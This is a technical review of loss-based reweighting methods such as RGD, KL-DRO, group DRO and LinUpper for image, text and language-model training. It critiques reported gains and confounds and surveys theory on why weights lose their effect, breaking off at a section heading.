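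The ERM baseline in the RGD paper looks weak. It scored 81.3 on MNLI, 87.9 on QNLI and 90.6 on SST-2, while Devlin and colleagues, who introduced BERT, reported development-set scores of 84.4, 88.4 and 92.7 for the base model. RGD raised the baseline scores to 83.1, 90.4 and 91.8, so on MNLI and SST-2 the reweighted model still did worse than ordinary fine-tuning did in 2018. Differences in the evaluation could account for some of this. But the 1.7-point gain on MNLI, over a baseline that is 3.1 points too low, may come from compensating for a poor training set-up, and reweighting might add little to a well-tuned baseline.

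The two EfficientNet results come from the largest model in the paper, an image classifier with 120 million parameters. On Cars, where the model identifies makes and models of car, the error rate fell from 8.0% to 7.4%. On Food101, accuracy rose by 0.1 points, one of the smallest gains in the paper.

DomainBed tests image classifiers on kinds of picture that were absent from training. Its PACS dataset, for example, has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, and a model trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. RGD raised the average scores of three existing methods. FRR, the best of them, went from 69.90 to 70.60, a version of FRR with a fixed last layer from 68.73 to 70.48, and SWAD, which averages the parameters from many points in training, from 68.15 to 68.63.

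The gains are in average accuracy and don't consistently extend to the hardest styles. With FRR, accuracy on clip art, the lowest-scoring of the four styles in the OfficeHome dataset, fell from 58.4 to 56.9. On PACS, the lowest score barely changed, from 82.2 on cartoons without RGD to 82.4 on sketches with it, because sketches lost two points while the other three styles gained. These results don't contradict the theory, since DRO's guarantee doesn't cover styles missing from the training data, but they make it harder to attribute the gains to the theory. Group DRO, which puts more weight on whole training domains with high losses, scored 65.1 on the same benchmark, below ERM's 67.6.

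Long-tailed CIFAR-10 is closer to the case that the subgroup argument describes. It contains small photographs in ten classes, with images removed from the training set until the largest class is up to 200 times the size of the smallest. The test set stays balanced. RGD raised accuracy from 65.98% to 67.90% at the most extreme imbalance and from 92.89% to 93.27% with no imbalance. Class-balanced loss, which uses the known class sizes, did better than RGD at the two highest levels of imbalance, reaching 68.89% at a factor of 200. One would expect this from weights with a ceiling, because examples in the smallest class would need 200 times the weight to give it the same total weight as the largest, and RGD can give them at most 2.72 times.

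Kumar and colleagues also applied RGD to meta-learning, where a model learns to pick up new tasks from very few examples. Here the weights apply to tasks instead of examples. On miniImageNet, average accuracy rose from 48.86% to 51.21%, and accuracy on the worst tenth of tasks rose from 30.94% to 33.33%. Both gains are about 2.4 points, so the method helped the hardest tasks about as much as the average task. On Omniglot with 20 characters to choose from, the worst tenth gained 2.3 points and the average 1.7, which looks slightly closer to the intended effect of helping the hardest tasks most.

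For tabular data, they added RGD to a method called MET-S. Mean accuracy on four multi-class datasets rose from 78.02 to 80.12, but two thirds of the gain came from one dataset, CovType, which rose by 5.6 points. The average on the binary datasets depends even more heavily on one dataset.

### Training from scratch

The paper reports three different ImageNet gains for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The gain is 1.01 points in the text, 0.67 in a table in the main part (78.44 to 79.11), and 0.9 in a table in the appendix (78.1 to 79.0). An earlier version had 78.1 and 79.11, which differ by exactly 1.01, so most likely the baseline improved and the old figure stayed in the text. The abstract that Kumar and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024 still has the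 1.01. The smallest gain is still about three times the standard deviation of 0.23 that Kumar and Suggala report, so RGD probably did improve this model, but by rather less than the abstract suggests.

DeiT-S has the same architecture as ViT-S but a stronger training recipe, which distorts the images more heavily. Reweighting improved its accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points, or 40 of the 50,000 validation images. The obvious explanation is that a good recipe already provides the benefit of reweighting.

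Label smoothing may be a simpler explanation. In the standard DeiT recipe, the training targets put about 90% of the probability on the correct class and spread the other 10% evenly over all thousand classes. Even a model that matches these targets perfectly has a loss of about 1.015. Kumar and colleagues used τ = 1 for this run, so if they computed the weights from the smoothed loss, every image was above the clipping level throughout training. All the weights would have been 1.65, and the reweighted run would also have been ERM.

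The two language pretraining experiments gave even less. BERT is pretrained to guess words hidden in a text. The paper's text reports a 0.2% gain in the accuracy of these guesses, but the table shows 71.31 against 71.35, a difference of 0.04 points. Neither figure would be enough on its own to recommend the method for pretraining.

The other experiment used a benchmark of one billion tokens and a 6-layer language model, trained for 100,000 steps with 256 texts per batch. Kumar and colleagues call the model miniGPT and cite the paper on MiniGPT-4, a vision–language system built on a much larger model, but they describe a minimal text-only transformer. Six layers at a common width of 512 would have about 19 million parameters, plus 15 to 30 million for a vocabulary of 30,000. Log-perplexity fell by 0.8%, from 2.922 to 2.898, which the paper rounds to 1%. Perplexity, the more usual measure,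 fell from 18.6 to 18.1.

This run also used τ = 1, and its average loss was nearly three times as high. The published algorithm assigns weights to samples, which for a language model could mean texts or tokens. If each text received one weight, based on its average loss per token, hardly any text would have been below the clipping level, and RGD would again have been ERM with a gradient 1.65 times as large. If each token received its own weight, the weights would have differed between tokens, because a model of this quality predicts many tokens with a probability above 37%, which puts their loss below the clipping level.

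### Clipping, wrong labels and rival methods

When Kumar and Suggala removed the clipping for ViT-S on ImageNet, accuracy fell by at least one point. That loss is at least as large as the gain over ERM by any of the three figures. Unclipped exponential weights, the version closest to DRO theory, were therefore no better than ERM in this test and may have been worse.

The 2023 paper attributes the loss to outliers, but the size of the gradient could also be responsible. An untrained classifier with a thousand classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 6.9. At γ = 0.5, its unclipped weight would be about 31 and would fall towards 1 as the model learns. A learning rate that suited the later steps could therefore be far too large for the early ones, even if no image were mislabelled or unusual.

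A second ablation kept τ fixed and varied γ, and accuracy stayed fairly stable. This makes γ easier to choose, but does less to show that the weighting causes the gain. RGD becomes ERM as γ approaches zero, so if the weighting causes the gain, the gain should shrink as γ does.

The ceiling limits the damage from wrong labels. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong, and that the model has a loss of 4 on each of these and zero loss on all the other examples. Exponential weights with γ = 1 and no clipping would give the wrong labels 93% of the total weight. RGD at τ = 1 gives them 29%, which is still more than the 20% they get under ERM. Kumar and colleagues tested RGD on CIFAR images with flipped labels. In discussing its limitations, they say RGD can handle benign noise but can fail under systematic or adversarial corruption. For such corruption, Kumar and Suggala suggest removing outliers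 from each batch before applying RGD.

The methods most similar to RGD are TERM and ABSGD, which use the same exponential but divide by an average and don't cap the loss. All three take about the same compute per step, so they have to be compared on accuracy and ease of tuning.

In that comparison, Kumar and colleagues gave TERM sharpness values from 0.2 to 5 and searched seven learning rates. ABSGD's temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 7 correspond to a sharpness between 1 and 0.14. Both methods could therefore use weights about as mild as RGD's, so the comparison is a reasonable test of the ceiling and the missing normaliser. The long-tailed CIFAR comparison is less even, because the researchers tuned TERM themselves but took ABSGD's scores from its paper. They also object that earlier studies of KL-DRO methods on large image datasets started from a pretrained network and adjusted only its last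 layer. They trained all of ViT-S from scratch, which is a harder test.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes about twice the compute per step, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.80% to 97.31%. Adding RGD raised it to 97.41%, with a spread of 0.09 over five runs, so it is hard to tell whether the weights helped.

### The learning rate

RGD's weights are never below 1, so for positive losses its gradient tends to be larger than ERM's. In the four-example batch the average weight is 1.41, which with plain gradient descent is like raising the learning rate by about 40% and then changing the balance between examples. The increase also varies during training. A classifier with a thousand classes starts with every loss far above τ = 1 and every weight at 1.65, and the weights fall towards 1 as it fits the training data. RGD thus applies its own decreasing learning-rate schedule on top of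 the user's.

A fair test would therefore give ERM the same choice of learning rates as RGD. For the 6-layer language model, Kumar and colleagues tuned the learning rate for RGD but kept the baseline at its default of 0.0016. This difference in tuning could easily account for the whole 0.8% improvement, and it probably did if the weights applied to whole texts.

In other experiments, the search for RGD covered five clipping levels and learning rates between 0.5 and 1.5 times the baseline's. For ViT-S and DeiT-S, the paper reports no tuning, with τ = 1 and the baseline's learning rate. But in their blog post, Kumar and Suggala say they tuned both settings in all their experiments. The two statements can't both be right. The paper's account is more specific. If it is correct, the ViT-S and DeiT-S results are stronger evidence for RGD, because nobody picked the best of several runs.

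Picking the best run matters more on small test sets. If five settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best of the five will average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. On a task like RTE, where repeated fine-tuning runs can easily differ by a point or more, that would look like a gain of over a point. Choosing the setting on separate validation data removes this bias, but not the advantage of having more settings to choose from. Kumar and Suggala say they used a held-out set.

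The paper's simplest experiment shows both the confound and what RGD adds beyond it. Kumar and colleagues fitted a linear model with ten features, five of which appeared in 50 training examples each and five in only one each. RGD found the coefficients of the rare features much faster. The data contained no noise, so ERM and RGD have the same solution and differ only in speed. Both used a step size of 4, but RGD's weights enlarged it. Raising ERM's step size for all examples would not have the same effect, because the coefficients of the frequent features would soon become unstable. RGD enlarges the steps mainly for examples that the model still gets wrong. This is a real benefit, but in this case it speeds up optimisation rather than improving generalisation.

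Adam removes much of the confound. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If all the weights equal 1.65, both the numerator and the denominator grow by that factor, so the step stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Slow changes in the average weight nearly cancel too, because the average of the square typically covers about the last thousand steps. The remaining effect comes from the relative weighting within a batch and between batches close together in time, which is what DRO is about.

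The cancellation isn't complete in practice. Many training recipes cap the length of the gradient before passing it to Adam, and larger gradients hit that cap more often. If the recipe adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, heavier weights on the data make that penalty relatively weaker. These effects are probably small at a factor of 1.65.

Researchers normally train BERT and vision transformers with Adam or a close variant, so the GLUE and ImageNet gains are less exposed to the step-size problem than the CIFAR gains, where plain gradient descent with momentum is usual. But *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) suggests that Adam already makes some of the correction that reweighting provides with plain gradient descent. It tested fixed weights based on how rare a class is. Weights proportional to one over the square root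 of the class frequency consistently improved on plain gradient descent across four problems, including a small transformer, but adding weights to Adam gave no improvement over Adam alone. Those weights didn't depend on the loss, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

A better control would divide RGD's weights by their average in each batch, which takes little compute. This would keep the mean weight at 1 and leave only the effect of the reweighting. If the gains remained against an equally tuned baseline, the learning rate could not explain them.

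### "Billions of parameters"

The claim that RGD scales to models with billions of parameters is sound with respect to compute. Kumar and colleagues describe the added compute as O(1), meaning it doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

If the claim about billions of parameters is read as a statement about results, no experiment supports it. The largest model tested, EfficientNetV2-L, is nearly 60 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's conclusion lists "fine-tuning Large Language Models" among the planned evaluations of the method's usefulness and limitations, and an earlier version listed training such models as future work. The published abstract is more careful and describes RGD only as computationally efficient.

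The gains in the paper aren't clear evidence that the method works on larger models either. They are largest in fine-tuning, on small datasets and with weak baselines, and close to zero in BERT pretraining and with the stronger ImageNet recipe. Model size, dataset size and recipe quality change together across these experiments, so the results can't isolate the effect of model size.

Anyone who tried RGD on a large language model would also have to retune the clipping level. Suppose that most texts have an average loss between 1.5 and 2.5 per token. At τ = 1, these texts would all get the same weight. At τ = 3, the weights would differ, but a text with a loss of 2.5 would weigh only 1.28 times as much as one with a loss of 1.5, because raising the clipping level also lowers the sharpness. At τ = 9, the ratio would be 1.11. Weights on single tokens would vary more, since token losses run from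 nearly zero to above 10, but the method would then emphasise hard tokens instead of hard texts.

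## Why weights can lose their effect in models that fit their training data

Even well-chosen weights may have no lasting effect on a large model. Weights matter when a model has to do worse on one example to do better on another. A model large enough to fit every training example exactly, which is called interpolation, faces no such trade-off. If every loss is zero, the weighted average is zero whatever the weights. Interpolation is the basis of the main theoretical objection to reweighting large models.

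However, many parameter settings can fit the same data, so the weights could still influence which one training reaches. That depends on the loss function and how long training lasts.

### Two points with weights 1 and 10

Logistic regression is a simple case. The model gives a point the score θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the score for a positive example and the negated score for a negative one. Suppose the training data consist of a positive example at (1, 0) with weight 1 and a negative example at (0, −1) with weight 10. Then m is θ₁ for the positive example and θ₂ for the negative one, so each parameter affects the loss on only one example.

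If gradient descent starts from zero and takes very small steps, each parameter θ grows at the rate w/(1 + exp(θ)), where w is the example's weight. The solution is θ + exp(θ) = 1 + wt, where t is the number of steps times the step size.

| t | θ₁ (weight 1) | θ₂ (weight 10) | θ₂/θ₁ | Direction of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.18 | 4.9 | 78.5° |
| 100 | 4.57 | 6.90 | 1.51 | 56.5° |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 11.51 | 1.25 | 51.3° |
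| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 16.12 | 1.17 | 49.4° |

With equal weights, the direction would be 45° throughout. Because the loss falls exponentially, the tenfold weight makes θ₂ larger than θ₁ by an amount that levels off at log 10, or about 2.3. Both parameters keep growing, so the ratio θ₂/θ₁ approaches 1. Predictions depend only on this ratio. At t = 100, the weighted model puts a new point at (4, −3) in the negative class. At about t = 1,000, it switches to the positive class, where equal weights would have put the point from the start.

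The 45° direction is the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that unweighted gradient descent converges to this direction, though very slowly, whenever a linear boundary can separate the classes. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why whole-number weights don't change the direction. A weight of 10 is equivalent to ten copies of the same point, which leave the margin unchanged.

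Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, bound the remaining distance from the maximum-margin direction after t training steps by a constant divided by log t. The weights affect the constant, which is smaller when they favour examples near the boundary. Giving hard examples more weight may therefore bring a model sooner to the solution ERM would reach anyway. They also show that the weights do change the final solution if no linear boundary separates the classes.

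These results concern fixed weights. Loss-based weights with a constant γ can also lose their effect by becoming nearly equal, because exp(γ × loss) tends to 1 as the loss tends to zero. In KL-DRO with a fixed radius, γ has to rise as the losses become more similar, so the weights need not become equal.

### Experiments on trained networks

The experiments that established the objection date from 2018 and 2019 and used networks that are small by current standards. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, with nine random initialisations. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but by the end, the share of test images classified as dogs had no clear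 relation to the weights.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, still showed an effect after 1,000 epochs, but lost it when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation. Discarding examples from one class, instead of giving them less weight, had a lasting effect, which fits the theory that the solution depends on which points are present and not on their weights.

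They also fine-tuned BERT on MRPC, the paraphrase task on which RGD did worse than ERM. With the most extreme weights, the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, compared with the three or four epochs people normally use to fine-tune BERT.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever predefined group has the highest loss. The algorithm stores one weight per group and updates it from the group's latest loss, much as the ALSO optimiser does. Using group DRO changed the run time by less than 5%.

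Each group in these datasets combines a correct label with a clue that can mislead. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" often, but not always, signal a contradiction between two sentences. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the sentences. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

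| Training | Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
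| | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Under standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, and group DRO barely helped on CelebA or MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement in this setting, but their figures include a 17-point gain on Waterbirds. Fitting the training data therefore doesn't always cancel the weights' effect.

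Strong regularisation and early stopping produced much larger gaps over ERM, partly because they made ERM worse. In a fairer comparison, with each method at its own best settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. These gains are still large, but they depend on group labels, which RGD doesn't use. A stronger L2 penalty didn't help BERT, the only language model in the study, but early stopping did.

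*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO noticeably improved average accuracy across groups on most datasets but converged slowly.

### What the proofs assume

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in DRO. Their main results need three conditions:

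- Every weight converges to a positive limit. RGD satisfies this if all the losses go to zero, because its weights then tend to 1. CVaR may not, because it gives the easiest examples no weight.
- The model is linear, with linearly independent inputs, or it is a fully connected network wide enough to behave almost like a linear model.
- Training uses a small learning rate and continues until the model fits the data.

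In a linear model trained with squared loss, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, so training can move the parameters only within the space that the n input vectors span. Exactly one reachable point fits all n targets, so changing the weights changes the path training takes to that point but leaves the endpoint the same. A very wide network stays close to a linear approximation throughout training, and the bound on the difference between the reweighted network and the ERM one is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the width, so making the network 16 times wider halves the bound.

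With logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation no longer holds. Zhai and colleagues therefore prove the unregularised result only for linear models, and add an L2 penalty for wide networks. For squared loss, if the penalised model still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most about a constant times √ε. So the penalty has to worsen the fit to the training data before the weights can matter much, which is consistent with the CelebA results.

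The authors acknowledge that such wide networks may not represent ordinary ones. They also accept that reweighting with early stopping beats ERM on some easy tasks, but cite two benchmark studies that found no significant improvement from it on real applications. Their theorems don't cover a transformer that trains for a few epochs.

### An objection that doesn't need interpolation

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that DRO can produce the same classifier as ERM even if the model makes errors on its training data. They assume that each example's test loss is 1 if it is misclassified and 0 otherwise, and that the worst-case distribution can reweight every example independently, within a limit on its divergence from the training distribution.

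Under these assumptions, the worst-case reweighting moves weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate. With a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5, an error rate of 5% becomes 38% in the worst case, and 10% becomes about 50%. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, unless the worst case reaches 100% for every classifier.

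Training normally minimises cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the correct answer) instead of the number of errors. Hu and colleagues show that this makes no difference in the ideal case of unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, where DRO can predict the most likely class for every input, just as ERM does. For finite data and models with a single output score, they prove that any point where DRO training could converge is also one where ERM with a steeper loss could converge. Clipped RGD is also ERM with a modified loss. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers but doesn't necessarily reduce errors when the data distribution changes.

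The argument is weaker for language models, because people often judge them by the probabilities they assign as well as by their errors. It also fails if all the examples in a group must be reweighted together, the remedy Hu and colleagues propose. In their tests of linear classifiers on a dataset of letters, the error rate under the worst shift in class proportions was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for ordinary DRO and 22.5% for the grouped version. But the grouped version's ordinary error was higher, at 19.3% against 14.3% for ERM.

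### Changing the loss or stopping earlier

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading effect of weights to the exponential tail of the loss, not to the size of the model. They propose a loss that falls more slowly for well-classified examples, for instance in proportion to 1/m. In the two-point example, θ³ then grows in proportion to wt, and the ratio θ₂/θ₁ tends to the cube root of 10, about 2.15, instead of 1. The weights therefore have a permanent effect, but it is smaller than their 10:1 ratio. For this reason, under their theory, correcting a 10:1 imbalance between classes calls for weights of about 1,000.

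They kept training networks after they reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance, and on 2% of CelebA, using ten random seeds for each. The new loss beat cross-entropy with the same weights by up to nine points. Early stopping improved both losses, but the new loss was still better on CIFAR-10 by a statistically significant margin. Early stopping is more practical for a language model because it keeps cross-entropy, which trains the model's outputs to be the next-token probabilities used to generate text.

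### Fine-tuning for one to three epochs

Large language models usually have enough parameters to memorise a fine-tuning dataset, but the objection applies only if they come close to doing so. In the two-point example, the ratio was still 1.5 when the loss on the lighter example had fallen to 0.01 (a 99% probability for the correct answer). Fine-tuning on free-form text for one to three epochs usually ends with an average loss well above 0.01. During the first epoch every text is new to the run, as in one-pass pretraining, so the model has had no chance to memorise it. Interpolation becomes more plausible in the second and third epochs, particularly on small datasets with short, predictable answers.

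Low-rank adapters make interpolation harder but don't rule it out. They freeze the pretrained parameters and train pairs of thin matrices, adding each pair's product to one of the model's matrices. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, rank-16 adapters on two matrices per layer have 8.4 million parameters. A dataset of 10,000 answers with 500 tokens each has 5 million tokens to predict. By this crude count, even the adapters could fit the data, given enough epochs. Full fine-tuning trains about 1,400 parameters per token and would probably fit the data sooner, so weights should lose their effect earlier than with adapters.

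Evidence from models of tabular data suggests that robust weights can work with very few trainable parameters. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), DRO raised average worst-group accuracy over ERM with all five fine-tuning strategies. With a small adapter on the input, accuracy rose from 45.45% under ERM to 66.64% under DRO. The best DRO result, 72.57%, came from training only 0.016% of the parameters. Fine-tuning the decoder trained about 51 times as many and reached 71.93%, so the number of trainable parameters made little difference between these two strategies. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) combines example weights with a low-rank correction to a model's output scores, and reports that a toy problem required both. That correction differs from a low-rank adapter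 inside a language model.

In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians. Standard group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models by an average of 1.91 points on the main categories and 1.64 on the subcategories. Their version, which gives extra weight only to persistently hard groups and limits how much, improved both scores for all four models. The models could plausibly have memorised the training set, which had only 1,268 sentences, but the weighting scheme still affected the results.

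Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found much weaker effects. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and selected the 2.5% of examples they expected to most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had small, inconsistent effects throughout training, whereas rewriting their answers had large effects. In a similar safety test on the 7-billion-parameter model, the score for refusing harmful requests was 0.84 without intervention. It stayed between 0.82 and 0.86 when Luo and colleagues reweighted or deleted the selected examples, but fell as low as 0.42 when they rewrote the answers to discourage refusal.

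This probably happened because the change was small. Doubling the weight of 2.5% of the examples raises their share of the total only to 4.9%, and RGD at τ = 1 can't even double one example's weight relative to another's. Interpolation doesn't explain the result well, because deleting examples changes the data that the model has to fit. Mild weights may therefore have little effect on a large model long before it fits its training data.

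A direct test would be to fine-tune the same billion-parameter model with fixed weights of 1 and 10 for one, three and thirty epochs, using both full updates and adapters, and compare its predictions with those of ERM as the training loss falls. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published.

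## Pretraining language models with loss-based weights

One-pass pretraining largely avoids the problem of memorised training data, and it is so expensive that even slightly faster learning would be worthwhile. Sow and colleagues tested loss-based weights in this setting on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Average benchmark scores rose by 1.0 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 1.4 points at 7 billion, but one task accounts for three quarters of the larger model's gain.

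### From losses to weights

The method turns the losses in a batch into weights in four steps:

1. Compute the average loss per token, ℓ, for each text.
2. Rescale the losses so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled loss is h = 2(ℓ − ℓmin)/(ℓmax − ℓmin) − 1.
3. Convert h into a score s.
4. Divide exp(s/r) by its sum over the batch, where r is a temperature.

Sow and colleagues compared three scoring functions. They preferred LinUpper, s = min(h + 1, 1), which rises with loss up to the midpoint between the lowest and highest losses and is flat above it. Quadratic, s = 1 − h², favours texts with losses near the midpoint, and Extremes, s = |h|, favours those near either end. The table shows all three applied to the four losses used earlier.

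| Weighting | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1 | Loss 4 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUpper, r = 0.4 | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.6% | 67.6% | 2.0 |
| LinUpper, r = 1 | 15.3% | 18.8% | 24.3% | 41.6% | 3.4 |
| LinUpper, r = 2 | 19.9% | 22.1% | 25.1% | 32.9% | 3.9 |
| Quadratic, r = 1 | 18.3% | 26.4% | 37.1% | 18.3% | 3.6 |
| Extremes, r = 1 | 29.0% | 23.6% | 18.3% | 29.0% | 3.9 |

The temperature starts at 100, which makes the weights almost equal while the model is still learning the basics. After a warm-up it drops to its final value, r. The hardest text in a batch can then weigh up to exp(1/r) times as much as the easiest, which is 12.2 times in the small models (r = 0.4), 2.7 times in the 1.4-billion-parameter model (r = 1) and 1.65 times in the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest (r = 2). RGD has the same maximum ratio of 1.65 at a clipping level of 1.

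LinUpper is clipped KL-DRO with a sharpness and clipping level that change with each batch. The sharpness is 2/(r × the range of the batch's losses), and the clipping level is the midpoint of that range. If the losses in a batch run from 1.5 to 3.5 and r is 2, the sharpness is 0.5 and the clipping level is 2.5. RGD with a clipping level of 1 would give all these texts the same weight because their losses are all above 1, and something similar may have happened in its small language-model run. LinUpper's weights also sum to one, so unlike RGD's, they don't raise the average weight and therefore the effective learning rate.

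The drawback is that one outlier sets the scale for the whole batch. If the highest of the four losses were 8 instead of 4, its weight at r = 1 would rise only from 41.6% to 44.7%, but the weights of the three ordinary texts would move closer together.

### A cap at twice the equal weight

Sow and colleagues justify their weights with a theorem about the speed of training. For gradient descent on M examples, it bounds how far the average loss is from its minimum after T steps. The bound is a constant divided by T, plus the average over all steps of

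δ = Σ (1/M − wᵢ)(ℓᵢ − ℓᵢ\*),

where ℓᵢ\* is the loss on example i at the optimum. The difference ℓᵢ − ℓᵢ\* is the gap that training can still close. δ is the plain average of these gaps minus their weighted average, so it is negative, and tightens the bound, when the weights favour examples with large gaps.

The theorem requires that no weight exceed 2/M, twice the equal weight, because each step moves the parameters closer to the optimum only if it is short enough for the most heavily weighted example. With a cap of c/M, the proof allows steps of 1/(4cL), where L limits how quickly the gradients can change. Values of c other than 2 also work. For example, a cap of 4/M would require steps half as long. The first term of the bound is proportional to c, so at c = 2 it is twice what the same proof gives for ERM. Reweighting improves the guarantee only if δ is negative enough to offset this increase.

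The proof also assumes that the losses are convex and that a single set of parameters minimises all of them at once, which is a form of interpolation. The theorem therefore supports a claim about faster training but gives little information about the quality of a fully trained model.

LinUpper also departs from the theorem by favouring large losses instead of large gaps. A page of random serial numbers has a high loss however long the model trains, so its gap is small, but LinUpper would still give it one of the largest weights. For non-convex losses, Sow and colleagues replace the gap with the squared length of each example's gradient, which would take extra computation.

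They present the cap as the main difference from DRO, whose weights they call "prone to overfitting to outliers", and they cite the RGD paper as an example. This is a fair objection to uncapped exponential weights, but it doesn't fit RGD well, since RGD also limits its weights.

Sow and colleagues' own derivation is also very close to DRO. They choose the weights that minimise δ plus r times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, with no weight above 2/M. Minimising δ means maximising the weighted average gap, so this is the KL-DRO problem with a cap on each weight. Without the divergence term, the solution gives a weight of 2/M to each example in the harder half and zero to the rest, which is CVaR with α = 0.5. They report that this version performs poorly in practice.

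LinUpper doesn't enforce the cap. At r = 0.4, the hardest of the four examples gets 67.6% of the weight, above the 50% cap for a batch of four. For the 7-billion-parameter run, Sow and colleagues plotted the largest weight at each step and found it was always below the cap of 0.0156. At r = 2 this was guaranteed, because no weight in a batch of 128 can exceed 1.65/128, or 0.0129.

### Small models: better on web text, worse on code

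The small experiments used GPT-2-style models with 124, 210 and 300 million parameters and drew equally on seven sources of text. The largest of these models saw only 960,000 texts of at most 512 tokens each, or less than half a billion tokens in total. The table gives that model's log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Source | ERM | LinUpper |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 4.27 | 4.20 |
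| Common Crawl (web pages) | 4.22 | 4.15 |
| Books | 4.02 | 3.96 |
| Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.85 |
| StackExchange | 2.49 | 2.50 |
| Scientific papers | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| GitHub (code) | 1.66 | 1.72 |
| Mean | 3.13 | 3.10 |

LinUpper improved results on the sources with the highest losses and worsened them on the source with the lowest, as one would expect from hard-example weighting. Ordinary perplexity fell by about 7% on C4 and rose by about 6% on GitHub. GitHub results also got worse at the two smaller model sizes, from 1.84 to 1.89 and from 1.67 to 1.73.

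The mean improved by 0.02 or 0.03 at every size. This is more surprising, because with equal sampling the mean is roughly what ERM minimises. The most likely explanation, as the theorem suggests, is that the weights speed up learning and the run ends before learning is complete. If so, the advantage might shrink in a longer run. Quadratic and Extremes both had a worse mean than ERM at all three sizes, so unequal weights don't help unless they favour the right texts.

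On four question-answering tests, the 300-million-parameter model averaged 39.4 with ERM and 40.9 with LinUpper. Three of the tests provide little evidence because the scores were close to chance. On the fourth, SciQ, the score rose from 49.0 to 51.8, but the test has only 1,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points.

Sow and colleagues also ran uncapped KL-DRO on this model. At temperatures of 0.4, 1, 2, 5 and 10, it averaged 35.7, 39.8, 39.9, 40.3 and 39.7. The sharpest weights, at 0.4, hurt performance substantially. The best setting, at 5, achieved more than half of LinUpper's gain, and the remaining difference is well within the noise. In a synthetic regression where a quarter of the data were outliers, KL-DRO diverged at the learning rate that worked for the other methods, and at a lower rate it converged more slowly than LinUpper. Most of the harm seems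 to come from high sharpness, and a cap is one of several ways to avoid it.

### Results at 1.4 and 7 billion parameters

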